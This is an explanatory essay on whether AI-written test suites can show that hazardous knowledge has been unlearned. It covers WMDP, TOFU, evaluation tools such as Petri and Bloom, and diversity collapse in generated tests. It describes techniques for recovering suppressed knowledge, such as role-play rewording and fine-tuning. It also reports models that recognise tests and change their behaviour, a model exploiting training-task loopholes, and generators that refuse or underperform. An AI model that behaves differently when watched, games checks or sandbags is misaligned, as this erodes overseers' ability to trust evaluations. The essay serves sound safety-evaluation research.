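# Can tests written by AI models show that a capability has been removed from another model?

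## What would it mean for a capability to be gone?

Large language models pick up hazardous knowledge from their training data, and developers have two main ways to remove it. They can filter the material out before training, or they can alter the trained model so that it no longer has the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Either way, someone has to check whether the knowledge, or the skill that depends on it, is gone. The usual check is a test suite, which is a set of questions or tasks, called probes, with a rule for scoring the answers. Experts used to write most test suites, but other language models increasingly write them. The model that writes the suite is the generator, and the model being tested is the target model.

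Suppose a developer uses unlearning to try to remove a target model's knowledge of hazardous biology. A generator writes 1,000 four-option questions on the subject. The model got 700 right before unlearning and gets 250 right afterward, about what random guessing would give. The developer would like to conclude that the model can no longer help anyone make a biological weapon.

The result shows only that on these questions, asked once each in English and in this format, the model did no better than random guessing. Even this slightly overstates the result, because random guessing on 1,000 such questions gives between about 223 and 277 right answers 95% of the time, and a model that retained 3% of the answers and guessed the rest would average about 273, which is within that range. More questions would reduce this uncertainty. The larger problem is that the developer has tried only one way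 of getting the knowledge out.

### How unlearning works, and what researchers test it on

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, which holds material the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds material it should keep. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for still performing well on the forget set and one for doing worse on the retain set. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts twelve recent methods into three families by how they build the forget-set penalty.

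Gradient- and preference-based methods lower the probability of the forget-set text. Gradient ascent, the crudest of these, reverses the usual training update and often wrecks the model. Negative preference optimisation is gentler because it measures each change against the original model. Representation-based methods work on the model's internal activations. The best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), steers the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, which leaves later layers with little usable information. Refusal-based methods train the model to answer forget-set questions with some form of "I don't know".

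Filtering the training data avoids the problem of erasure because the model is never trained on the material. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write that methods that act during training offer a verifiable guarantee of this kind but cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained.

Most tests use one of two benchmarks. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Academics and consultants wrote its 3,668 four-option questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, at a cost of more than $200,000. Random guessing scores 25% on average. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the writers asked only about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, so the score measures that knowledge indirectly. The researchers also tested one model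 on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive. It scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

The same paper introduced RMU. It took one model's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and a larger model's from 75.3% to 30.7%, while their marks on a general knowledge exam fell by two points at most. These are models from 2023 and the figures are history, but the reasoning around them is still instructive. Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use. Later in the paper they conceded that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Both remarks are about the same low scores. (A score of 31.2% is also not quite chance. If the model either had an answer or guessed, it still had about one in twelve.)

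*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, gives up realism for control. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because these authors exist nowhere else, researchers can easily build a reference model, a comparable model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. For each question, the benchmark calculates the probability that a model gives to wrong answers relative to a paraphrased right one. Its main measure, forget quality, is a statistical test of whether these values have the same distribution in the unlearned model and the reference model.

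WMDP has no such reference model. Building one would mean retraining a large model on data that excludes the relevant biology, which Qiu and colleagues consider generally infeasible at this scale.

### Refusal, suppression, removal

A capability is what a model can do under some feasible way of using or modifying it, while a tendency is what it does by default. The 1,000-question test directly measures a tendency, and capability has to be inferred from the results.

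The score could reflect any of three states of the model: refusal, suppression or removal. A model that refuses still has the knowledge but declines to give it. If the capability is suppressed, it doesn't appear in ordinary use, but someone who tries can recover it with little effort. If it has been removed, there is nothing left to recover.

The literature uses "removal" and "suppression" inconsistently, often to describe the method rather than the outcome. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reserves "suppression-based" for methods that lower the probability of text about the target. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, sorts methods by whether their designers intended removal or only suppression, and notes that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. A method intended to remove a capability may only suppress it, and according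 to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most gradient-based methods do only suppress. The same survey ranks outcomes from behavioural suppression, through weakened internal representations, to true forgetting, with each level holding against a stronger adversary than the one before. The lowest level holds only against people who lack the weights and ask in standard ways, and the survey treats the highest as an open problem.

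What would removal be, exactly? Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition for single facts. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a developer unlearns this. Now imagine that the true year had been 1949 and everything else had gone the same way. If the method removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method, removal means

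I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition is clean, but it applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of what the model has learned, as Deeb and Roger themselves point out. Much of biology is not like that. A model that has lost a fact may be able to work it out again from related ones, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that evaluations which ignore such correlated facts often make unlearning look considerably more effective than it is.

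Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, judge unlearning at the level of the whole data set. They say a model has unlearned something only if it is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. They argue that most of what the field calls unlearning, including what WMDP scores measure, is really suppression, editing or refusal.

This means that zero knowledge is not necessarily the right target for the developer with 250 right answers. A retrained model may still give partly correct answers, as Yoon and colleagues observe, while a model that refuses everything gets a "better" forgetting score even though it resembles the retrained model less. A reference model with ordinary college biology could probably rule out some implausible options and score above 25%, so a drop all the way to chance might be a sign of suppression.

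A dangerous model can also meet the retraining standard. If the reference model can do the harmful task anyway, by piecing it together from harmless material, then a model that matches it has been successfully unlearned in Yoon and colleagues' sense but is still dangerous. A developer worried about weapons cares about making the model unable to do the task, which is a different goal from removing the influence of some data.

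### Four claims

"The capability is gone" can then stand for at least four claims, roughly in order of strength:

1. The model fails these probes.
2. The model fails on every input, so long as nobody changes its weights or activations.
3. No cheap modification of the model restores the capability.
4. Restoring the capability costs as much as teaching it to a reference model.

The 1,000 questions support only the claim about these probes, not a broader one. Li and colleagues went further with RMU, and their attempt shows how hard it is to generalize from a set of failed probes to every possible input. They took one biology and one cyber question and ran an automated search for input text that would draw out the answer. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Despite this apparently strong evidence, other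 researchers later got hazardous information out of RMU models with handwritten attacks, according to Deeb and Roger.

Li and colleagues excluded modifications that take little effort from their threat model. They reasoned that a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before it offers the model to users. Whether the capability is gone for someone who can train the model further remains an open question, since brief retraining often restores unlearned knowledge.

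A capability comes closest to being removed, in the sense people usually mean, when the unlearned model needs as much training to acquire the skill as a reference model does. Meeting this standard doesn't guarantee safety, and it doesn't strictly imply that the skill is hard to restore. If a few hundred documents are enough to teach a reference model the skill, then an unlearned model that needs the same few hundred has lost everything it could lose, but anybody who has the documents can still restore the skill in an afternoon. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated context, sometimes includes an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. For an inability argument, the absolute amount of training needed matters at least as much as the comparison with the reference model.

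### The elicitation space

Elicitation is any attempt to get a model to show a capability. The elicitation space is the set of all methods available to a specified actor with specified access and resources. This space has several dimensions, and the developer's test suite held all of them fixed while varying the subject matter of the questions.

The evidence is plainest for wording. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to a small Llama model that had learned about the TOFU authors. Several of the resulting models had a forget quality above 0.91, meaning that a statistical test could hardly tell them from the reference model on plain questions. A second model then rewrote the 40 questions about the forgotten authors, using role-play, hypothetical framing and similar devices, and revised the attempts that failed. Between 72.8% and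 84.3% of the responses leaked targeted facts, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning, so by this measure unlearning had achieved very little.

The exact rates are uncertain. An automated judge counted a response as a leak if it scored above a fairly low threshold, and when the researchers checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven. Even a model that had never been trained on anything about the authors would probably have a leak rate above zero. Still, only a very inaccurate judge could explain the gap between near-perfect forgetting and a leak rate above 70%.

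In the same study, plain versions of the questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time. Language may still matter, because the study didn't combine the translated questions with role-play or the other framings. Together, the two results show that a test suite can look thorough in one respect, such as language, and miss a failure in another, such as framing.

The format of a question also affects whether a model answers it correctly. A model that picks the wrong option on a multiple-choice question may still write the right answer when it is given no options, and Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning has worked. Context supplied by the user, such as worked examples, a textbook chapter or half of the answer, can also turn a failure into a success, but the more the user supplies, the less that success shows about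 the model.

A test can miss a capability if it allows too few attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as a probability of success under a computing budget, ranging from tasks that are practically impossible to tasks that the model solves reliably, with a region of high variance between them. Suppose a model solves a task once in a hundred tries on average. A test suite that tries the task once will almost always record a failure, but a user who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. How much that helps depends on whether the user can recognise the good answer. The user may be able to check computer code by running it, but a laboratory protocol is much harder to check.

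Tools and scaffolding extend what a model can do without changing the model itself. Scaffolding is software that breaks a task into steps, feeds results back to the model and retries after errors. It may let a model complete a task that it can't do in a single attempt. Similarly, a model with a search engine may find information that unlearning removed. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights. It is one kind of tampering attack, which is any elicitation that alters a model's weights or internal activations.

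A claim that a capability is gone is incomplete unless it specifies who would be trying to use it, because access determines how much of this space a person can explore. Someone who uses the model through a company's interface (an API) can vary wording, language, format and context, and can build scaffolding around the model. But attempts cost money, and the company can watch for suspicious patterns and close the account. The user can fine-tune the model only if the company sells that service, and only on its terms. Someone who has downloaded the weights has none of these limits. They can sample as often as their hardware allows, edit activations and retrain on any data, and no one can take the copy back. So the same model, with the same test results, may for practical purposes lack a capability when used through the API but have it for someone with the weights.

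### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A capability is present for an actor if at least one method in the actor's elicitation space, E, brings it out, and absent if every method in E fails. One clear success therefore shows that the capability is present, however many attempts failed before it. Failures show that it is absent only if the tests have covered all of E, which is far too large to test completely.

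*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability differently, counting it as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. This definition is sensible for comparing models but too lenient for assessing misuse, because an attacker needs only one method that works, even if the average is low. The paper does distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can draw out, from absent ones, which need explicit training, but a low average could mean either.

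Showing that a capability is present also requires assumptions. One right answer to a four-option question doesn't show that a model has the capability, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A success after fine-tuning may mean that the fine-tuning taught the answer, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found signs that some retraining tests add the information they are meant to detect. But an evaluator can check for guessing by asking the question again without the options, and can check whether fine-tuning taught the answer by running the same procedure on a reference model, if one exists.

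Concluding that a capability is gone requires a different kind of premise. Let S be the finite set of methods the evaluator tried. If every method in S failed, we can conclude that every method in E would fail only if some method in S would have worked whenever any method in E does. This is a premise about coverage, the share of a defined space of cases that a test suite reaches. The test results can't establish it, because they look the same whether the capability is gone or survives in a case the suite missed.

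The size of a test suite is weak evidence that a capability is gone. Ten framings, eight languages and two formats give 160 ways to ask each question, not counting repeated attempts, tools or fine-tuning. The developer's 1,000 questions all used the same one of these, and 1,000 more of the same kind would leave the other 159 untested. Since nobody can try everything, the developer has to argue either that the untested methods would give similar results or that the suite tested where a surviving capability was most likely to appear. If another AI model wrote the suite, that argument has to start with how that model produced the questions.

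## How do models write tests, and how do these compare with tests written by people?

Model-written tests go back to a 2022 Anthropic project, described in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). The researchers had language models write test items because crowdworkers were slow and expensive and suitable existing data was not always available. The project produced 154 datasets, from simple yes/no questions to sentence schemas that took several rounds of generation and filtering. Crowdworkers rated the items highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels, in some cases more often than they agreed with the labels in corresponding human-written datasets. The datasets also led to new findings, for example that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer.

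These checks cover only questions that already exist. A crowdworker can tell whether a question about power-seeking is relevant and correctly labeled, but not whether the suite lacks the one question that would have revealed the behavior. A developer who wants to conclude that a capability is gone needs to know about missing questions, and can look for them by following the production process from the start.

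### From a description to a score

The pipeline usually works as follows. A person describes the capability, and a person or a model divides it into categories and adds a few example items. The generator model then writes new items in batches. A judge model removes the poor ones, and a program removes duplicates. The target model's answers are then scored against an answer key or by another judge model. Items can be lost at every step, and the final score won't show that they are missing.

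If the developer with the unlearned biology model writes a description requesting questions on "knowledge of hazardous biology", the generator will probably write questions about facts. The suite may then contain nothing on working out why an experiment failed, which is a separate skill and could be more useful to an attacker. Some tools expand the description before using it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool in which one model first writes a detailed account of what the test should measure. The later stages all work from that account, so anything it leaves out is likely to be missing from the test.

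A gap in the list of categories is just as hard to see, because a subject that nobody listed doesn't appear in the results. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) uses documents to set the scope instead. The user supplies texts, and the generator must quote the passage that supports each answer. The quotations make the answers much easier to check, but the suite can cover only what the documents contain, and a cautious developer may well leave out the most hazardous ones.

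Example items influence the format of the tests a model writes. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues tested whether models favour themselves when they judge between options. Without examples, the generator produced a different kind of scenario, which was also valid but drew out the bias less reliably. One example raised the measured rate of bias, and further examples of the same kind added little. So a good example can make a test suite more sensitive to one form of a behaviour but less likely to cover others.

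Models also differ in the questions they write. When the same team had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Developers try to get a wider range of questions by varying the instructions. In 2024, researchers who rebuilt some of Anthropic's 2022 questions asked for 40 at a time and added one of fifteen framings to each request, such as a moral dilemma or a historical setting. Any other framing had to come from the generator unprompted, and generators tend to produce repetitive questions.

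Filtering removes bad questions and some good ones. The 2024 group had a judge model rate every question from 1 to 10 and discarded those below 7. They also checked whether a model could give both the best and the worst answer to a question when told to, and discarded or revised questions where it couldn't. For a trait such as power-seeking, this check catches confusing questions. For a capability, it would throw out any question that the model always gets wrong, including the hardest valid ones, and the researchers recommend it only for tendencies. Selecting for clean questions can also reduce variety. In Shashidhar and colleagues' comparison of generators, human reviewers judged 96% of o3-mini's questions valid, but its questions covered a narrow range and were often routine. Qwen2.5 32B had the most varied questions and slightly lower validity.

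Removing duplicate questions is particularly risky in tests of unlearning. YourBench converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups questions whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.9. It keeps one question from each group, for instance the one nearest the middle, and gives it more weight if the group was large. This is sensible for a test of general knowledge, where ten versions of one question add little, but an unlearned model's result can depend on the wording, as the role-play versions of TOFU's questions showed. If a plain and an unusual version fall into the same group, YourBench will tend to keep the more typical one.

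Bloom's judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the main result is the percentage of conversations that score 7 or higher. One clear success in 200 conversations is enough to show that a dangerous capability is present, but it gives a result of 0.5%, which looks close to zero on a chart.

### Petri and Bloom

Newer tools test the target model through conversations instead of a fixed list of questions. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A person writes a seed, a short description of a scenario, and an auditor model acts it out with the target, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target calls. A judge model then scores the transcript. By default, the auditor makes up new details on every run, so two runs of the same seed can differ considerably.

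Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the library to 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once against each target, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judges from different companies scored them all. The main change was an attempt to make the scenarios more realistic, because many models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Together, rewritten seeds and a filter on the auditor's messages cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. The rewriting also made opportunities for bad behaviour appear later and among more mundane material. Some targets scored lower for acting on their own initiative only because they missed these opportunities.

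In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic describes the third version, released at the same time, as easier to adapt, and it works together with Bloom. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the target gets its real tools, but the auditor still makes up most of the results they return. Meanwhile, recognition of tests has grown. In November 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema 2026) cited a finding from Anthropic's latest system card that in 43% of audit transcripts, a reading of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activations suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure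 for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. As cheema notes, Anthropic gives little indication of which way the choices shifted, or by how much.

Petri explores widely, while Bloom measures one chosen behaviour in depth. To validate Bloom, its developers gave a model secret instructions to show one of ten quirks and checked whether Bloom could distinguish this model from the same model without the instructions. Bloom succeeded for every quirk except self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. The developers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of the best judge model, and the two sets agreed most at the top and bottom of the scale.

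These are good results, but another experiment in the same work shows that a negative result can mislead. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues kept the scenarios, the target and the judge fixed and changed only the model that held the conversations. One of the quirks was to become steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Most of the models drew it out clearly, with the quirky model scoring about six points above the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 the difference was only about one point. A developer who had tried only GPT-5 might have reported that the quirk was nearly absent.

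Judge models have biases of their own, and may favour text written by related models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 did so by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. The small effect of the label on the newer models is reassuring, but a judge may still share the generator's idea of what the behaviour looks like and overlook the same unusual cases.

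Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows how far one leading developer relies on tests of this kind. The behavioural audit consists of about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly written by hand. Claude Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the usual safeguards, acted as the investigator, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. Anthropic says that full coverage is impossible and lists seven blind spots, including that most sessions are in English and few are very long. It also says the audit is inherently limited because some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of sessions.

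The same card relies much more on people for its tests of dangerous biology. Virologists and other specialists probed the model directly, and outside organisations such as SecureBio helped develop the automated tasks. The generated audit does score help with biological weapons, but as part of a study of the model's behaviour. Anthropic cautions that when scores are this low, measures such as cooperation with misuse mainly reflect how willing the model is to give slight help, not how serious the help would be. An audit like this can be a useful guide to how a model behaves without supporting any claim about what it cannot do.

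### One trait, two sets of authors

One of the 2022 project's collections has 24,500 multiple-choice questions on sixteen traits, including the desire for power and the willingness to coordinate with other AIs. People wrote about a third of the questions and an early version of Claude wrote the rest, so the collection can be used to study how much it matters who wrote a test. The 2024 group gave both sets to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku and compared the answers. All three models have since been superseded. If the two sets measured the same traits equally well, a model should have answered them in much the same way.

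Answers to the human-written and model-written questions differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. After four repeated runs, the differences were statistically significant for 14 of the 16 traits. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer 25% of the time on the human-written questions and 88% on the model-written ones.

That last comparison is uncertain, because the researchers also found that the collection's entire answer key for power-seeking was reversed, as was the one for wealth-seeking. If the data behind the 88% still contained this error, the true figure would be 12%, and the model-written questions would have made Haiku look less power-seeking than the human-written ones did. With or without the error, anyone who relied on the published questions alone could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

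The sets also differed in format and quality. The human-written questions had a consistent format and always ended with a cue for the answer, while the model-written ones used a variety of headings and never had the cue. Some of the model-written items had no question at all, and others appeared more than ten times. In a few, the answer options included a hint about which one was "correct". Formatting alone can change a model's answers, so part of the gap may be unrelated to the subject matter.

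Still, the subject matter did differ. A simple classifier using embeddings of the questions could identify with 99% accuracy who had written each one. The researchers were unsure how much weight to give this measure, but found it striking because they had trouble telling the sets apart when they read a random sample. When they asked another model to describe the differences, it listed formality, readability, real-world context and choice of topic.

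GPT-4o mini, chosen as the judge partly because it was from a different model family than the generator, gave the model-written questions an average of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the human-written questions and 7.5 for Anthropic's own hand-written examples. The human-written set had real faults, so it was not a gold standard. The judge also rated each question individually for relevance, clarity and correct labels, so a test suite can score well and still leave out half the subject.

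The group then regenerated the questions with newer models and better prompts. The gap in answers shrank to 2–3 points, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%. Better generators surely helped, but the researchers also had to extract the main topics from the human-written questions and tell the generator to write about them. A developer who generates a suite because no human-written one exists can't do that.

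When a score suggests that a supposedly removed capability is still present, people usually read the transcripts, find the faulty answer key or leading question, and correct the result. They tend to stop investigating when the score suggests that the capability is gone. If changing who writes the test can move a result by 20 points, some of these reassuring scores will be due to the choice of author, and developers are least likely to catch those errors.

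However, the study measured tendencies rather than capabilities. When a model is asked whether it would like more influence, it has no fact to recall, so its choice may depend on small differences in tone. A model that has learned the answer to a virology question should be able to give it whether a person or a model wrote the question. The gap could therefore be much smaller for capability tests of ordinary models. This reasoning is less secure for unlearned models, because their answers can depend so much on wording. The 14- and 23-point gaps are a reason to compare human-written and model-written capability tests too, but they don't indicate how large the gap would be in those tests.

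### What a correct ranking can show

The best evidence in favour of generated tests of knowledge comes from YourBench. Shashidhar and colleagues took seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and had models write new questions on each from a few Wikipedia pages, for under $15 in total. Eight language models took both versions and ranked in the same order on each, a rank correlation of 1. Separately, twenty trained annotators reviewed about 2,000 generated questions, with three ratings for each, and found around 85% of them clear, sensible and answerable from the source. This is strong support for using generated tests to compare two ordinary models' knowledge of a subject such as anatomy, and at that price a developer has little reason not to run one.

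An order says nothing about how high the scores should be. Write c for the share of tasks a model can do under the best elicitation, and s for its score on a suite. If

s = f(c)

and f is any increasing function, the suite ranks every model correctly. Suppose three models can do 90%, 60% and 30% of the tasks, and the suite finds half of this in each case. They will score 45%, 30% and 15%, in perfect order, with every score far too low. YourBench's own results show something similar, since the models scored lower on the generated versions than on the originals without changing places.

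Shashidhar and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the new questions are harder. They may be, but faulty questions also lower scores. If 15% of the questions on a four-option test were faulty and a perfect model had to guess on those, it would score about 89%. This is only an illustration, because the 85% validity figure comes from a different set of generated questions. Faulty questions don't distort a comparison between models if they lower every model's score equally, but they can make it look as though a model lacks a capability that it has.

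The tests might not even rank an unlearned model correctly. The MMLU questions and their generated counterparts have the same format and plain style, so a model that has suppressed its knowledge of virology could fail both but still answer when asked in another way. The two tests would agree perfectly about this model. Their agreement shows that one test can replace the other, but it does not rule out a weakness they share.

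### Items a generator won't write or can't check

When tests cover dangerous capabilities, the generator may also refuse to write the most relevant questions, or write milder ones instead. A developer who keeps logs can count the refusals, but milder questions are harder to spot. If the developer asks for a question on a hazardous technique and the generator writes one on laboratory safety, the question may well pass the filter because it is clear, correct and roughly on the subject. With enough such replacements, the suite mostly tests harmless parts of the field.

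Some indirect evidence suggests that this risk is real. Bloom passes its detailed description of the behaviour to every stage partly to prevent safety refusals, so its developers had evidently expected or encountered them. The 2024 group found that Claude models in particular sometimes refused to answer questions about manipulating people or spreading misinformation. Anthropic reports that even a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards removed, occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. In the last two cases the models were answering questions or doing tasks, not writing tests, so the results don't show how often a generator softens its items. Refusals also don't block all such work, since the WMDP++ benchmark contains questions that GPT-5.2 wrote.

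WMDP checked its deliberately mild questions against a more sensitive private set, and a developer could do the same for a generated suite. Experts would write a small private set of the most relevant questions, and the developer would compare the target's scores on the two sets. A large difference would suggest that the generator had avoided the core of the subject. Similar scores would be reassuring, but only for the formats and wordings that both sets use.

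The other problem is difficulty. If both the generator and the judge are language models, the suite may contain few tasks beyond what they can check. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues advise against using Bloom where success depends on objective correctness, as in complex mathematics or working code, because the judge may not be capable enough to tell whether an answer is right. Anthropic met a related limit when it used older models to check some of the training tasks for Mythos 5.1. They missed loopholes that the newer model later exploited. Weaker models found more of the loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions, so the limit is not fixed. Still, the episode suggests that a generator from last year, used in the ordinary way, is a poor choice for testing a model from this year.

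In biology, checking is difficult even with specialists involved. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated biology tests, partly because the scoring can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not function. Rejecting an answer that would have worked is a false negative. Anthropic also notes that Mythos 5.1 makes biology mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. If a model like that wrote the answer key, another model acting as the judge would probably miss some of its errors and mark the target model's correct answers wrong.

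A lack of hard tasks can matter even when the target model fails the easy ones. An ordinary model that fails easy tasks will usually fail hard ones too. This is less safe to assume after unlearning, because the training may have suppressed answers to textbook questions like those in the forget set while leaving more practical skills usable.

Some tasks are much easier to set than to solve. A generator can multiply two large prime numbers and give the target the product to factor, or plant a flaw in a program for the target to find. In both cases the answer is available without solving the task. This makes difficult generated tests more practical in parts of mathematics and computer security. It helps less with laboratory work, where the only way to check a protocol fully is to carry it out, which nobody should do to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

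## Do model-written tests keep returning to the same few ideas?

A model that can write good questions may still keep writing the same ones. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini 200 times for five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, clearing the conversation between requests. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. This tendency of generated items to concentrate on a few ideas, formats or topics is called diversity collapse.

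The repetition rate depends heavily on the subject and on the embedding model used to measure similarity. With the same procedure, 8.4% of creative-writing prompts generated late in a run repeated early ones, compared with 4% of packaging ideas. Each figure comes from a single run, and two items counted as near-duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.85. When Lingo and Chhajer recomputed the packaging figure with a different embedding model, it fell from 4% to 0.8%.

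A suite of 1,000 biology questions that repeatedly covers the same topics is less likely to detect knowledge that survived removal. A model that fails one question also tends to fail its near-duplicates, so near-duplicates provide less statistical evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

Of these studies, the exam-question experiment is the closest to capability testing. Most of the others measured variety in stories, metaphors, survey answers, chatbot replies or data for training other models, and none measured it in a test suite for a dangerous capability. The causes of repetition probably apply to such tests too, since the same models write both, but the percentages may differ.

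### Why generated text concentrates

A language model writes by drawing each word from a probability distribution learned in training, so common ideas come up often and rare ones hardly ever. If a model writes a particular kind of question once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, note that rare, difficult and safety-relevant cases are among those this kind of sampling reaches least.

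Training on human preferences makes common ideas more common still. Developers ask raters to compare answers and then train the model towards the ones they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text. They model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that the model gave it before this training, ε is noise, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and checked whether the more probable answer got the higher overall rating. It tended to, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

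Preference training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving far from the original model. Among equally good answers, the optimum under that penalty gives each one a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two questions are equally good, and the original model writes one 80% of the time and the other 20%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the shares become 94% and 6%.

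Variety also disappears at other stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured it on 15 tasks at each stage of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. One variant lost 62% of its variety of meaning when it learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, and only another 4 percentage points in preference training. A second variant, which continued from the imitation stage with answers from more sources, recovered to 38% below the original but then lost 23 percentage points in preference training. Both finished with little more than a third of the original variety, while versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93%.

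*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), however, found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's answers even on questions that the model had not yet solved.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of different wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss was among correct answers. It was 83% on an instruction-following test and 38% on a coding test.

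Model-written text can vary in wording but still repeat the same few ideas. In story writing, the finished reasoning variant of Olmo 3 scored higher than the original model for variety of vocabulary (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). A developer who skims a generated test suite for repeated phrases could therefore miss that the tests cover a narrow range of ideas.

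Fine-tuning can reduce a model's tendency to repeat the same answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. On large opinion surveys, answers from three of their four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from human respondents. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, some models' answers varied more than people's. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought both the more repetitive and the more varied models closer to the human level. A generator fine-tuned on enough expert-written probes might therefore become as varied as the experts, though a developer with that many expert probes has less need of a generator.

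Writing questions in separate batches makes the repetition worse. By the last batch in Lingo and Chhajer's experiment, GPT-5 mini had written 995 questions but had no record of them, so it drew from the same distribution as at the start.

### Measuring repetition

The simplest measure is mean pairwise similarity. A program converts every item into an embedding, computes the cosine similarity of each pair (1 for items with the same meaning, around 0 for unrelated ones) and takes the average.

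Another approach is to have a person or a model label each item with the idea it uses. If idea k accounts for a share p_k of the items, the entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k, and the exponential of the entropy is the effective number of ideas. For ten ideas, this number is 10 if all are equally common and much lower if one dominates.

The Vendi score does something similar without labels. It starts from the matrix of similarities between all n items, with every entry divided by n. The eigenvalues λ_i of this matrix add up to 1, and the score is

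exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

Suppose 100 probes form two groups of 50, with identical probes within each group and nothing in common between groups. The matrix has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and 98 of zero, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2. For comparison, Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 answers to the same prompt scored about 3.4 on average for the original Olmo 3 and about 1.8 for the finished versions.

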